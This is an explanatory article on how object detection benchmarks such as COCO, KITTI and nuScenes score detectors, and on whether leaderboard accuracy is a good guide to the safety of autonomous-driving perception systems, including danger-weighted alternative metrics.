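# Object detection benchmarks and the safety of deployed perception systems

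## How detection benchmarks score a perception system

An object detection benchmark is a fixed set of images or laser scans in which people have marked every object of certain kinds, together with a rule for scoring software that tries to find those objects. The software, called an object detector, is now nearly always a neural network. Researchers score many detectors on the same test data by the same rule and publish the ranking as a leaderboard. Detectors are also used in products. *A Comparative Analysis of Object Detection Metrics with a Companion Open-Source Toolkit* (Padilla, Passos and colleagues, 2021) mentions factory inspection, video surveillance, medical image analysis, traffic monitoring and autonomous vehicles. In several of these, an object that the software misses can lead to an injury. People disagree, chiefly in automated driving, about whether a high place on a leaderboard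 is good evidence that such a product is safe.

### From sensor to steering wheel

For each object it reports, a detector outputs a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", a bounding box, and a confidence, usually a number between 0 and 1. In a camera image the box is a rectangle. Driving systems need positions in space, so they use a cuboid standing upright on the road. *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) represents this cuboid mainly with seven numbers: three for the centre, three for height, width and length, and one for rotation about the vertical axis. Benchmark labellers draw boxes of the same form, which researchers call the ground truth, though labellers make mistakes.

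The raw data come from cameras, lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) and radar. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a widely used driving benchmark of the same name, describes how the three complement each other. Cameras capture edges, colour and lighting, which help distinguish kinds of object, but working out 3D positions from images is hard. Lidar gives accurate positions, typically out to 50–150 metres, but few of its laser points land on thin or distant objects. Radar reaches 200–300 metres and measures speed directly, but its returns are even sparser and less precise than lidar's.

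In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) assembled a driving system for the CARLA simulator that illustrates how a car uses the detector's boxes. At each time step, the detector takes a lidar scan and returns a set of boxes. A tracker links these to the boxes from earlier scans so that the system can follow each object over time, and estimates the object's speed from how far its box centre moved between the last two steps. The planner takes the tracked objects and the intended route and outputs waypoints, the positions the car should pass through. A controller turns the waypoints into steering and throttle. Many systems also have a trajectory predictor between the tracker and the planner to forecast where other road users will go.

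These later stages change the effect of a detection error. Schreier and colleagues' system discards every box with a confidence below 0.3 and passes an object to the planner only after tracking it for four consecutive frames. This keeps a phantom object that appears in a single frame from reaching the planner, but it also delays the detection of a real child who steps out from behind a van. Liao and colleagues point out that a tracker can also bridge gaps, so missing an object in one frame out of several may do no harm. They also describe how a car can crash even when the detector errs on the cautious side. If it places an object nearer than it is in two successive frames, the tracker and predictor can derive a wrong motion from those two boxes. A detection benchmark doesn't measure these effects because it scores the boxes as they leave the detector.

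### Matching boxes to labels

Scoring starts with a yes-or-no question about each predicted box: does it count as having found something? The usual test is intersection over union, or IoU. For a predicted box $B_p$ and a labelled box $B_{gt}$ of the same class,

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(B_p \cap B_{gt})}{\text{area}(B_p \cup B_{gt})}$$

with volumes in place of areas when the boxes are cuboids. The value is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. Take a car 4.5 metres long and a predicted box of exactly the right size that sits one metre too far back. The two boxes share 3.5 metres of length and together span 5.5, so the IoU is 3.5/5.5, or about 0.64. A pedestrian's box may be only half a metre across, and there the same one-metre error leaves no overlap at all.

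The organisers of a benchmark set an IoU threshold, often 0.5, for matching predicted boxes to labels. The best-known matching procedure is that of COCO (Common Objects in Context), a benchmark of everyday photographs, and a copy of its scoring code on the model-sharing site Hugging Face shows the steps. For each image and class, the program sorts the predicted boxes by confidence and works down the list. Each box takes the label with which it has the highest IoU, provided that this IoU reaches the threshold and no more confident box has already taken the label. A box with a match is a true positive. A box without one is a false positive, or phantom object, even if it is a second box on a pedestrian the detector has already found. Labels left over at the end are false negatives, or missed objects. A badly placed box therefore adds two errors, a phantom object and a miss for the real object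 next to it.

Two ratios follow from the counts of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. A detector can easily do well on only one of them. Padilla and colleagues imagine a detector that puts boxes of every possible size on every pixel. It has perfect recall because it finds every object, but its precision is close to zero.

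### From precision and recall to mAP

A real detector trades precision against recall through its confidence threshold. If engineers accept only boxes scored above 0.9, they get few false detections and many misses, and at 0.1 they get the reverse. Average precision, or AP, summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. The scoring program lowers the threshold one box at a time and recomputes precision and recall at each step. As more boxes are included, recall never falls but precision can rise or fall, so a graph of precision against recall tends to zigzag.

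Padilla and colleagues work through an example with twelve photographs, twelve labelled cats and twelve predicted boxes. The eight most confident boxes are all correct, which gives a precision of 1 at a recall of 8/12, or 0.67. The ninth is a false positive, and precision drops to 8/9, or 0.89. The last three are correct, which raises precision to 11/12, or 0.92. Recall is also 11/12, because the detector never finds the twelfth cat. Before measuring the area under the precision-recall curve, the program removes the dip by replacing the precision at each level of recall with the highest precision the detector reaches at that recall or any higher one. Precision is then 1 up to a recall of 0.67, and 0.92 from there to a recall of 0.92, where the curve ends. The area under the curve is the average precision (AP), which is 0.67 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.92, or about 0.90.

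AP is calculated for a single class. Mean average precision (mAP) is the unweighted mean of the APs of all classes, so traffic cones count as much as pedestrians in a driving benchmark. COCO repeats the entire calculation at ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and takes the mean. The car box with an IoU of 0.64 counts as a correct detection at three of these thresholds and a false positive at the other seven, so a detector scores higher if it draws its boxes tightly as well as finding objects. COCO also reports AP separately for small, medium and large objects. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), one of several recent reviews that treat COCO's version as the default, credits these stricter scores with speeding up work on precise localisation.

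*Context in object detection* (2025), for example, compares published detectors by the COCO figure wherever the original papers give it. Other benchmarks score detectors differently. The driving benchmark KITTI requires an IoU of 0.7 for cars, and older contests sampled the precision-recall curve at 11 points, whereas COCO samples it at 101. An mAP of 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the data and scoring code used.

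AP uses a detector's confidence scores only to rank its boxes, so halving every score would not change the AP. But a car that discards boxes scoring below 0.3 would then lose many of its detections.

### The nuScenes Detection Score

The nuScenes benchmark consists of 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, labelled twice a second. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) reports that the validation portion alone holds roughly 122,000 labelled objects within scoring range. A predicted box matches a label if their centres are close enough together on the ground, regardless of overlap, so a pedestrian's box that is one metre off can still match. The scoring program computes AP for distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres and averages over these limits and ten classes.

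Caesar and colleagues chose centre distance over IoU partly to separate finding an object from judging its size and heading, and partly to compare camera-only detectors, which often misjudge distance, fairly with lidar ones. The choice affects rankings. On bicycles, the camera-only detector MonoDIS moved ahead of two lidar detectors when the team switched measures.

Position, size and speed still matter to a planner, so the benchmark measures them separately, on the boxes that match a label within 2 metres, and combines everything into the nuScenes Detection Score:

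$$\mathrm{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\left[5\,\mathrm{mAP} + \sum_{i=1}^{5}\bigl(1-\min(1, E_i)\bigr)\right]$$

Half of NDS comes from mAP and a tenth from each of the five average errors $E_i$. Caesar and colleagues' results for MonoDIS and the lidar detector PointPillars show how the parts add up.

| Part | What it measures | PointPillars | MonoDIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | finding objects without phantoms | 0.305 | 0.304 |
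| Translation error | distance between box centres on the ground | 0.52 m | 0.74 m |
| Scale error | 1 − IoU after aligning centre and heading | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Orientation error | difference in heading | 0.50 rad | 0.55 rad |
| Velocity error | difference in velocity | 0.32 m/s | 1.55 m/s |
| Attribute error | share of wrong attributes, such as sitting for standing | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| NDS | the combined score | 0.453 | 0.384 |

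PointPillars and MonoDIS have about the same mAP, and most of the gap in their NDS comes from velocity. PointPillars scores 0.68 out of 1 on velocity. MonoDIS scores 0, because its average error is 1.55 m/s and the formula caps each error at 1. It would also have scored 0 with an average error of 15 m/s.

PointPillars and MonoDIS tied on mAP but differed widely on individual classes. PointPillars had an AP of 59.7% on pedestrians and 1.1% on bicycles, while MonoDIS had 37.0% and 24.5%. Anyone choosing between them for a city with many cyclists would want the per-class figures.

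### Ten pedestrians

A smaller, invented example shows what AP leaves out. Suppose three detectors are tested on a set containing ten labelled pedestrians. Every correct box they draw matches its label exactly, so the IoU threshold makes no difference.

Suppose two detectors each find nine out of ten pedestrians and report no false detections. The first misses a pedestrian 10 metres ahead of the car, and the second misses one 80 metres away. Both have a precision of 1 up to a recall of 0.9, where the precision-recall curve stops, so both have an AP of 0.90. (COCO's 101 sampling points give 91/101, which rounds to the same figure.) At 50 km/h, a car covers 10 metres in about 0.7 seconds and 80 metres in nearly 6, so the second detector will have many more chances to find the pedestrian it missed.

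The remaining detector finds all ten pedestrians but also reports a phantom in the car's own lane, with higher confidence than any of the real ones. Its precision is 0 after the first box, then rises through 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 to 10/11 once all ten pedestrians have been counted. The smoothing step raises every earlier value on the curve to 10/11, so the AP is also 10/11, or about 0.91. The detector most likely to make the car brake hard for nothing therefore scores slightly higher than the one that misses a person directly in front of the car. Without smoothing, its AP would be about 0.80, and it would score lower.

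If the phantom had ranked last by confidence, the AP would have been a perfect 1.00, because the detector would have reached full recall before its only mistake. The planner might still receive the phantom. For example, if the phantom's confidence were 0.6 and the system's cut-off 0.3, it would pass just as the real boxes did.

nuScenes would treat the example a little differently. Its version of AP leaves out the parts of the curve where precision or recall is below 10%, which shifts the numbers slightly. And as Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, explain, NDS counts only labelled objects within a set distance of the car, a distance that depends on the class, so the pedestrian at 80 metres might not count at all. That is a crude allowance for danger, and it does nothing inside the limit. Philion and colleagues observe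 that a detector with a constant phantom directly in front of the car gets roughly the same mAP as one with a constant phantom 30 metres behind it.

### What "safe" means

Engineers and regulators in automated driving define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk of harm to people inside or outside the vehicle. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how the driverless-taxi company Waymo applies this definition. Its reviewers judge a particular configuration of hardware and software in a particular vehicle for a particular use, taking into account where the cars will drive and how many there will be. Among other things, they predict collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compare these rates with a benchmark for human drivers. The detector is one component under review, and its shortcomings are one possible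 cause of a hazard.

Safety in this sense depends on both the system and where it is used. The same detector could be part of an acceptably safe shuttle that drives slowly around a campus and an unacceptably dangerous car on a motorway. The word "unreasonable" also leaves room for judgement. Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets, and Waymo (2025) acknowledges that companies have not agreed on how to show that a vehicle is ready.

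The law has moved towards the same definition. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable safety risk, and the rules centre on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. A representative of Japan told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on such arguments and on monitoring cars in service "than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. A minimum mAP would be a pass/fail criterion.

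A leaderboard ranks detectors by how well their bounding boxes match the labels on recorded data, while safety concerns how often and how badly a whole system hurts people where it operates. There are four main views on what a detector's rank indicates about safety, and a person can hold more than one of them.

- **Accuracy is a usable guide.** Better detectors generally make for better driving, and Schreier and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two in simulation.
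- **The scores weigh errors wrongly.** Philion and colleagues argue that a mistake should count according to its effect on what the car does, which mAP ignores.
- **The test data differ from the world of use.** Caesar and colleagues themselves note that driving datasets cover particular operational domains, and a score from one may not hold in another country, at night or in the rain.
- **Only the whole system can be safe or unsafe.** Favarò and colleagues hold that no single method covers all the risks, so that even an excellent detection score is at most one piece of the evidence.

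## The case for using leaderboard accuracy as a guide to safety

A car can't avoid a pedestrian its detector has missed unless it has a separate safeguard, such as an emergency brake with its own radar. Proponents of using leaderboard accuracy as a guide to safety therefore argue that a detector which finds more of the labelled objects, with fewer false detections, gives the car's planner better information. On this view, an engineer who knows nothing else about two detectors should expect the one with the higher score to be safer, even if mAP doesn't measure safety itself. The simulations of Schreier and colleagues, in which higher-scoring detectors tended to have fewer collisions, lend this some support.

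The rest of the argument is that accuracy is easier to measure than driving performance. Schreier and colleagues call scores on recorded data "quick, cheap, and safe" compared with tests in which the system drives. In their study, computing the scores took about four minutes per detector, while driving one detector through 36 simulated routes of about 1.5 kilometres each took three days on one graphics card. For all 16 detectors, that is roughly an hour against 48 days. Tests on real roads require even more, because somebody has to sit in the car and everyone nearby shares the risk.

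A fixed test set also makes results repeatable. Two groups that run the same detector on the same images with the same code should get the same number, whereas traffic differs on every drive across a city. A newcomer can therefore compare a detector with hundreds of others without rebuilding them. According to CodeSOTA's *COCO Benchmark*, COCO has been cited more than 45,000 times. In *RF-DETR*, Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) complain that recent detectors are too closely suited to COCO, but they still attribute the field's sustained progress largely to standard benchmarks such as COCO and its predecessor, PASCAL VOC.

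### From photographs to traffic

PASCAL VOC, a yearly contest that began in 2005, set the pattern of shared images, shared labels and one score. By 2012 it had 20 classes and about 10,000 images, mostly with the object near the centre. A box counted as correct at an IoU of 0.5. ImageNet, better known for its image classification contest, added a detection contest with 200 classes in 2013. Both contests scored detectors on finding and naming objects, and accepted loosely drawn boxes.

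COCO followed in 2014 with cluttered everyday scenes, in which many objects are small or partly hidden, and with stricter IoU thresholds. Ultralytics, the company behind the popular YOLO detectors, lists 118,287 training images, 5,000 validation images for development, and 20,288 test images for benchmarking. The organisers keep the test labels private and score submissions on their own server. On COCO's 2017 task page, they wrote that they aimed to "push the state of the art in object detection forward", and they set no goal there for any particular use.

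The KITTI driving benchmark contains 7,481 training images and 7,518 test images, with 80,256 labelled objects in total, according to its page, *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*. It ranks detectors by average precision and by a version of that measure that accounts for each object's heading, because a car's heading helps to predict where it will go. Entrants must use one set of parameters for the whole test, so they cannot adjust the detector for each image.

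However, KITTI was small, and its recordings show only sunny and cloudy days, as Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz point out in *Domain-centric ADAS datasets* (ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems). They counted 4,487 pedestrians in KITTI and 767,542 in the Waymo Open Dataset. Waymo's dataset and nuScenes both came out in 2019. The main score for Waymo's data weights each correct detection by how accurately the detector estimates the object's heading, and the nuScenes score also takes speed into account. Defenders of leaderboards can fairly say that the organisers have responded to criticism, since each new driving benchmark gave credit for more of what a planner needs.

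### Where the scores stand

Researchers usually quote COCO results in points out of 100, so an mAP of 0.66 becomes 66. CodeSOTA's *Microsoft Common Objects in Context* lists record scores of 37.4 in June 2015, 43.3 in May 2020 and 58.9 in July 2021. Progress then slowed, with the record reaching 65.5 in March 2024 and its current 66.12 in September 2025, set by a detector called ScyllaNet. The next three entries all have 66.0. None of the top four comes with a paper, so outsiders can't easily check how they achieved their scores. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduces a large vision model from Meta that scores 66.1 on the validation images, describes COCO as "mostly saturated".

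The most accurate detectors are often too slow for a vehicle. According to CodeSOTA, many process fewer than five images a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels nearly three metres in a fifth of a second. But fast detectors are catching up in accuracy. The largest version of Robinson and colleagues' RF-DETR takes 17 milliseconds per image and scores 60.1, and they believe it is the first real-time detector to score above 60.

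On nuScenes, the best NDS is now far above the 0.453 of PointPillars. In HyperAI's November 2025 list, *3D Object Detection On Nuscenes*, the detector EA-LSS is first with 0.78, followed by two with 0.77. EA-LSS places its matched boxes an average of 0.23 metres from the labelled centres, less than half the error of PointPillars, and its mAP of 0.77 is about two and a half times as high. According to the results tracker Wizwand, the best NDS on the validation data in June 2026 was 0.782, so the top score on this leaderboard has hardly changed either.

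For years, people usually looked up such rankings on Papers with Code, a free site that had linked papers to code, datasets and tables of results since 2018. Its owner, Meta, closed it around 24–25 July 2025, according to *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025*, a page by CodeSOTA, which now competes for the same readers. An archive of the old data survives, but nobody updates it. A member of Hugging Face's open-source team, nielz_r (2026), announced a revival in which AI agents read papers and fill in the leaderboards, and he checks the results himself. COCO was among the first benchmarks he included. One person who replied was glad because object detection had been especially frustrating. Everyone claimed to have the best model, they said, and "you end up having to test manually" to find out who was right.

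### Errors in the labels

A benchmark score depends on the accuracy of the labels, and COCO's labels have several kinds of error. Crowd workers named the classes in each photograph, clicked on up to ten examples of each class, then traced every example with a polygon. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024) inspected thousands of these annotations in *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*. Many outlines follow the object's edge only roughly or include whatever stands in front of it. Some apples and doughnuts have no label, and some bunches of bananas share a single label. The validation set also has 410 pairs of near-duplicate outlines, often with different class names, such as an armchair labelled both "chair" and "couch".

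Singh and colleagues built COCO-ReM, a corrected version of COCO. They redrew the outlines with Segment Anything, a model that traces objects when prompted, and took missing objects mainly from LVIS, a more thorough labelling of the same photographs. They then checked the validation set by eye. It grew from 36,781 objects to 40,689. All fifty published detectors they tested scored higher on the new labels, the strongest detector by 7.7 points, and some pairs swapped places in the ranking.

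The label errors that Singh and colleagues corrected matter less for driving than the change in scores suggests. Their study scored detectors on how well the pixels of their outlines overlapped with the labels, while a driving system mostly uses boxes. Redrawing the labelled outlines raised the average score of four strong detectors from 49.6 to 57.3, and the later steps, which mainly added missing objects, lowered it to 55.5. At an IoU of 0.5, where a rough match is enough, the old and new labels gave similar scores, so most of the disagreement was about where exactly an object ends. A better outline of a bicycle's wheels adds little when the planner only needs to be told whether there is a cyclist ahead.

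A second relabelling bears more directly on boxes. Zimmermann, Szeto and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking a Benchmark*, describe Sama-COCO, for which up to 500 people at a time went over all 123,287 training and validation images, with instructions to draw tighter outlines and split crowds into individuals. They trained the same detector once on each set of labels. The version trained on COCO's labels scored 1.9 points higher in box mAP when tested on COCO's validation labels, but 1.8 points lower when tested on Sama's. The photographs were the same, so which version scored higher depended on the labelling style each had learned.

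Zimmermann and colleagues also scored the two sets of human labels against each other, treating one as a detector's output. The box mAP was 47.0 in one direction and 48.3 in the other, even though the relabellers had started with COCO's outlines on their screens. The best detectors score 66 against COCO's labels, but this doesn't show that they agree with COCO better than a careful second team of people does. A detector can protect its average precision by ranking its doubtful boxes last, while human labels have no confidence scores. Without a useful ranking, precision stays roughly level as recall rises, so average precision is about precision times recall. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the two sets scored 62 to 64, as expected if about four in five boxes in each set matched a box in the other (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64). Zimmermann and colleagues do not consider either set better.

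Better training labels can even lower a detector's leaderboard rank. *Pseudo-Labeling Driven Refinement of Benchmark Object Detection Datasets* (2025) compares a detector trained on COCO's original labels with one trained on a corrected version, MJ-COCO. The corrections lowered the score on COCO's own validation set from 45.3 to 43.3, but raised it on Sama-COCO's labels (44.7 to 45.7), the large dataset Objects365 (28.8 to 30.2) and PASCAL VOC (62.4 to 62.9). Anyone choosing by the COCO leaderboard would have picked the detector that did worse on the other three.

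The defenders' best reply is that changing the labels moves box scores by one or two points in these experiments, while the record has risen by almost 29 since 2015. Labels can also be corrected, and both COCO-ReM and Sama-COCO are public. These points address random labelling mistakes better than systematic ones. If labellers regularly skip a certain kind of object, the benchmark counts correct detections of it as false positives, and a detector that has learned to skip it too avoids that penalty.

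### Tuning to COCO

Researchers spent a decade keeping whatever raised the COCO score, so some of the gains may be specific to COCO. The main evidence on this comes from Roboflow, a company that hosts datasets and also develops RF-DETR, so it has an interest in the outcome. In *Roboflow100-VL*, Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025) assembled 100 datasets from areas such as medicine, industry, sport and aerial photography, with 564 classes in all. They retrained each detector on each dataset before testing it, so the comparison shows whether a detector's design and training recipe work elsewhere. It does not measure how a detector trained in one place performs in another.

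Robicheaux and colleagues compared YOLOv8 with the newer YOLOv11 in three sizes. YOLOv11 scored 2.0, 1.9 and 1.2 points higher on COCO, but only 0.4, 0.0 and 0.1 points higher across the 100 datasets. The researchers suggest that the newer models may be overfitting to COCO, which means learning its peculiarities at the expense of general skill.

Their own figures allow a milder reading. Going from the smallest YOLOv8 to the medium one adds 12.9 points on COCO but only 1.5 on the other datasets. Making a network bigger doesn't tailor it to COCO, yet the benefit shrinks to about an eighth on the other datasets, nearly as much as the benefit of the newer version does. Perhaps detectors score closer together on the 100 datasets because even a small detector does well after training on a narrow task.

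Robinson and colleagues suggest a plausible reason why gains on COCO may shrink on other datasets. Most papers, including theirs, report results on COCO's validation images, which researchers also use to choose settings. If a team tries many settings and publishes the best result, that result is partly luck. Their example is D-FINE, a detector whose developers searched extensively for good settings on those images. On the usual average over ten IoU thresholds, D-FINE leads RT-DETR, the detector it builds on, by 6.0 points on COCO but only 1.0 on the 100 datasets. Robinson and colleagues say D-FINE does worse than RT-DETR on the 100 datasets, but this is true only at an IoU of 0.5, where D-FINE scores 85.5 and RT-DETR scores 85.7.

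Their results for medium-sized detectors also contain the strongest evidence for the defence.

| Detector | COCO | Average over the 100 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 47.3 | 56.5 |
| YOLOv11 | 48.3 | 57.0 |
| RT-DETR | 49.0 | 59.6 |
| LW-DETR | 52.6 | 59.8 |
| RF-DETR | 54.7 | 61.7 |
| D-FINE | 55.0 | 60.6 |

The detectors rank in the same order in both columns, except that the top two swap places. Choosing from this list by COCO score alone would have given the best or second-best detector for the other tasks. A detector that beat another on COCO usually beat it elsewhere too, although the size of its lead on COCO was a poor guide to the size of its lead on other tasks.

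Training settings that work well for a benchmark can be unsuitable for a car. Robinson and colleagues give the example of flipping training images upside down, a common way to add variety to a dataset. They advise against it for a pedestrian detector in a self-driving vehicle, because the detector may then report reflections in puddles as pedestrians. Few photographs in a general test set would reveal the problem.

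### When a gap is too small to matter

The four best entries on the COCO leaderboard are within 0.12 points of each other. Several factors unrelated to a detector's quality, including the labels used to score it, change scores by more than that. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a detector on COCO that scored 40.3 on COCO's labels and 39.1 on Sama's.

The software that runs the detector can also change its score. YOLOv8's developers report 50.2 for the medium model. Robinson and colleagues got 49.3 when they ran it in a format suited to fast hardware, and 47.3 after also switching to the less precise arithmetic that such hardware often uses. At 47.3 it ranks below RT-DETR in the table, though it would rank above it at 50.2. D-FINE fell from 55.1 to 0.5 in the same conversion, until they changed the export code. A published score may therefore belong to a different file from the one in the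 product. Robinson and colleagues recommend measuring speed and accuracy on the same file, which would remove much of this difference with little extra work.

A detector may also lead only because the validation set happens to contain scenes that suit it. *GRAIN* (2026), a paper on giving detectors a second look at parts of an image, estimates this uncertainty by bootstrapping. This means drawing images at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the original, then recalculating the difference between two detectors. After 2,000 samples, the spread of the differences shows how much the result depends on the particular images. Both detectors are scored on the same images in each sample, so a batch of hard images doesn't count against only one of them.

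A detector's score also depends on chance during training, because the network starts from random values and sees its examples in random order. Bootstrapping over images does not capture this variation. Measuring it requires training the same detector several times, which is expensive for large models, and the leaderboards list only one score per detector, with no range. It is therefore hard to tell from the published rankings how much of a half-point lead comes from a lucky training run.

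Defenders can concede all of this, because their argument doesn't depend on small differences in score. Schreier and colleagues recommend the scores for "rougher comparisons among models" and for trying out ideas quickly. Used that way, a leaderboard gives an engineer good reason to drop a detector that scores 40 when others of the same speed score 55, but no reason to prefer ScyllaNet at 66.1 to its rivals at 66.0.

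## The case for weighting detection errors by danger

A detector can gain several points of mAP by finding more parked cars on the far side of the street, which its vehicle would not have hit, but it loses only a tiny fraction of a point for missing one cyclist who is about to cross the road. Critics of mAP argue that safety evaluations should weight each error by the harm it could cause. Since about 2020 they have proposed scores that try to do this. The simplest need only the position and velocity of each object, while others need a trained planner or injury statistics.

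### Weighting objects by position and speed

One approach keeps precision and recall but lets dangerous objects count for more. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give each object a weight that they call its criticality. They assume that the car and the object will both keep their present speed and direction, and work out three quantities: the distance $d$ between them now, the distance $r$ at their closest approach, and the time $t$ until then. Each quantity gives a value between 0 and 1:

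$$\kappa_d = \max\left(0,\,1-\frac{d^2}{D^2}\right),\quad \kappa_r = \max\left(0,\,1-\frac{r^2}{R^2}\right),\quad \kappa_t = \max\left(0,\,1-\frac{t^2}{T^2}\right)$$

The engineer chooses the cut-offs $D$, $R$ and $T$, beyond which a value is 0. If the object is moving away, $\kappa_r$ and $\kappa_t$ are also 0. The weight combines all three values:

$$\kappa = 1-(1-\kappa_d)(1-\kappa_r)(1-\kappa_t)$$

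The weight is therefore high if any one of the values is high. With cut-offs of 30 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds, a car that keeps pace 15 metres to the side has a weight of 0.75, and one that is 28 metres behind and falling back has a weight of 0.13. But an oncoming car 40 metres away that will pass safely in the next lane, 3.5 metres to the side, has a weight above 0.99, because the formula does not include lanes.

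Ceccarelli and Montecchi then replace the counts in precision and recall with sums of weights:

$$P_R = \frac{\sum_{TP}\kappa}{\sum_{TP}\kappa' + \sum_{FP}\kappa'},\qquad R_S = \frac{\sum_{TP}\kappa'}{\sum_{TP}\kappa + \sum_{FN}\kappa}$$

Here $\kappa$ comes from the labels and $\kappa'$ from the detector's own estimates of position and velocity. Neither ratio can exceed 1. The paper links the weighted recall $R_S$ to safety and the weighted precision $P_R$ to reliability, since a false detection near the car can interrupt the drive. The critical average precision is the area under the new precision-recall curve.

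Weighting errors by danger separates the two detectors that each missed one of ten pedestrians and tied on AP. Suppose the pedestrian 10 metres ahead has a weight of 1, the one 80 metres away 0.1, and the other eight 0.5 each, for a total of 5.1. If the detectors estimate the weights correctly, the one that missed the near pedestrian has a weighted recall of 4.1/5.1, or 0.80, and the one that missed the far pedestrian has 5.0/5.1, or 0.98.

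However, because weighted recall mixes labelled and estimated weights, overestimating the weight of one object can offset missing another. Suppose two cars each have a true weight of 0.5, and a detector finds only one of them but places it too close, so that its estimated weight is 1. The weighted recall is then 1/(0.5 + 0.5) = 1, a perfect score despite the missed car. The overestimate does lower the weighted precision to 0.5.

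To see whether the weights change rankings, Ceccarelli and Montecchi ran nine detectors on the nuScenes validation scenes, scored them only on cars, and tried 1,500 combinations of cut-offs. The weighted ranking differed from the ordinary one in 567 combinations when a match required box centres to be within 0.5 metres of each other, and in 1,425 when the limit was 4 metres.

Many of these changes were between detectors with nearly equal scores. Seven of the nine detectors were lidar-based variants of PointPillars, and their APs were within 0.05 of one another. The other two used only cameras and scored lower in every comparison in the paper's tables. In one of the settings that changed the ranking most, the detector with the best AP dropped to fourth place, but the weighted scores in second, third and fourth place were 0.8839, 0.8838 and 0.8837. The new leader had a clearer margin, with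 a score of 0.8912. A buyer choosing between a camera-only detector and a lidar one would have made the same choice with either score.

The weights made more difference to whether a single detector looked usable. When one of the lidar detectors had to find nearly all the cars in a scene, its ordinary precision quickly fell towards zero because it reported so many cars that weren't there. With some choices of cut-offs, its weighted precision was still above 0.8 at a weighted recall of 0.9. Many of its errors involved cars that were far away or heading elsewhere.

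Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues first presented their safety score in 2020 and describe it in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025). The score uses safe driving distances to determine which objects matter. These distances come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for how much room a car should leave around itself. The scoring program predicts every road user's position over the time the car would need to stop, plus 10%. A missed object is safety-critical if it would come too close within that time, so more objects become critical on wet roads, where stopping takes longer. The program then estimates the impact speed and the likely injury. It multiplies the score for the whole frame by a factor based on the worst such miss: 0.9 if a crash would have almost no effect, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious ones and 0 for a probable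 death.

In an example from KITTI, the detector found five of nine objects and reported no false positives. One of the objects it missed was a cyclist on a collision course, which Volk and colleagues had created by raising the speeds in the recording. Precision was 100%, but the safety score was 0. This contrast is weaker evidence for the safety score than it seems, because anyone who checked recall, which was only 56%, would also have seen a problem.

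A simulated country road is a better example. It contained only two other objects, one so far away that it didn't matter and detectors rarely found it. The detectors YOLOv3 and RRC had mAPs of 0.60 and 0.14 there, but their safety scores were 0.78 and 0.79. Across all the tests, though, Volk and colleagues found that their safety score followed a similar trend to mAP.

### Which way a box is wrong

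A detector can also find an object but put the box in the wrong place. IoU treats errors in either direction alike, but a box that is too far away may cause the planner to leave too little room to stop, while one that is too near makes the car brake early.

In their 2022 paper, Liao and colleagues proposed a stricter requirement for a safe detection. Seen from the car, the predicted box must completely cover the labelled one, and it must not be farther away. The far side of the box can be wrong, because the car would hit the near side first. The current version of their score, which Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, call Uncompromising Spatial Constraints or USC, multiplies a measure of coverage by a measure of distance:

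$$\mathrm{USC} = \frac{\text{area}(P\cap G)}{\text{area}(G)} \times \left(\prod_{i=1}^{3}\min\left(1,\frac{g_i}{p_i}\right)\right)^{1/3}$$

In the first factor, $P$ and $G$ are the predicted and labelled boxes as they would appear in a camera image. In the second, $p_i$ and $g_i$ are the distances from the car to three points on each box: the closest point and the outermost visible corners on the left and right. (The 2026 paper prints "max" instead of "min", but its explanation and the 2022 version both fit "min".)

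USC gives full marks to any box that meets the requirement, however much too near it is. Liao and colleagues therefore also use a graded measure, ego-centric IoU or EC-IoU. ("Ego" is the field's word for the vehicle that carries the sensors.) It gives each point of the labelled box, seen from above, a weight of

$$\omega = \left(\frac{\text{distance to the centre of the labelled box}}{\text{distance to the point}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

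so that parts nearer to the car count for more. A larger $\alpha$ strengthens the effect, and an $\alpha$ of 0 gives ordinary IoU. The numerator is the weighted area of the overlap, and the denominator is the weighted area of the labelled box plus the unweighted part of the prediction that lies outside it.

A car 4.5 metres long whose rear bumper is 10 metres ahead shows the difference. The values below are for a predicted box that is the right size but one metre out of place, with $\alpha$ set to 2 and EC-IoU calculated only along the car's length.

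| Predicted box | IoU | USC | EC-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m too near | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 1 m too far | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

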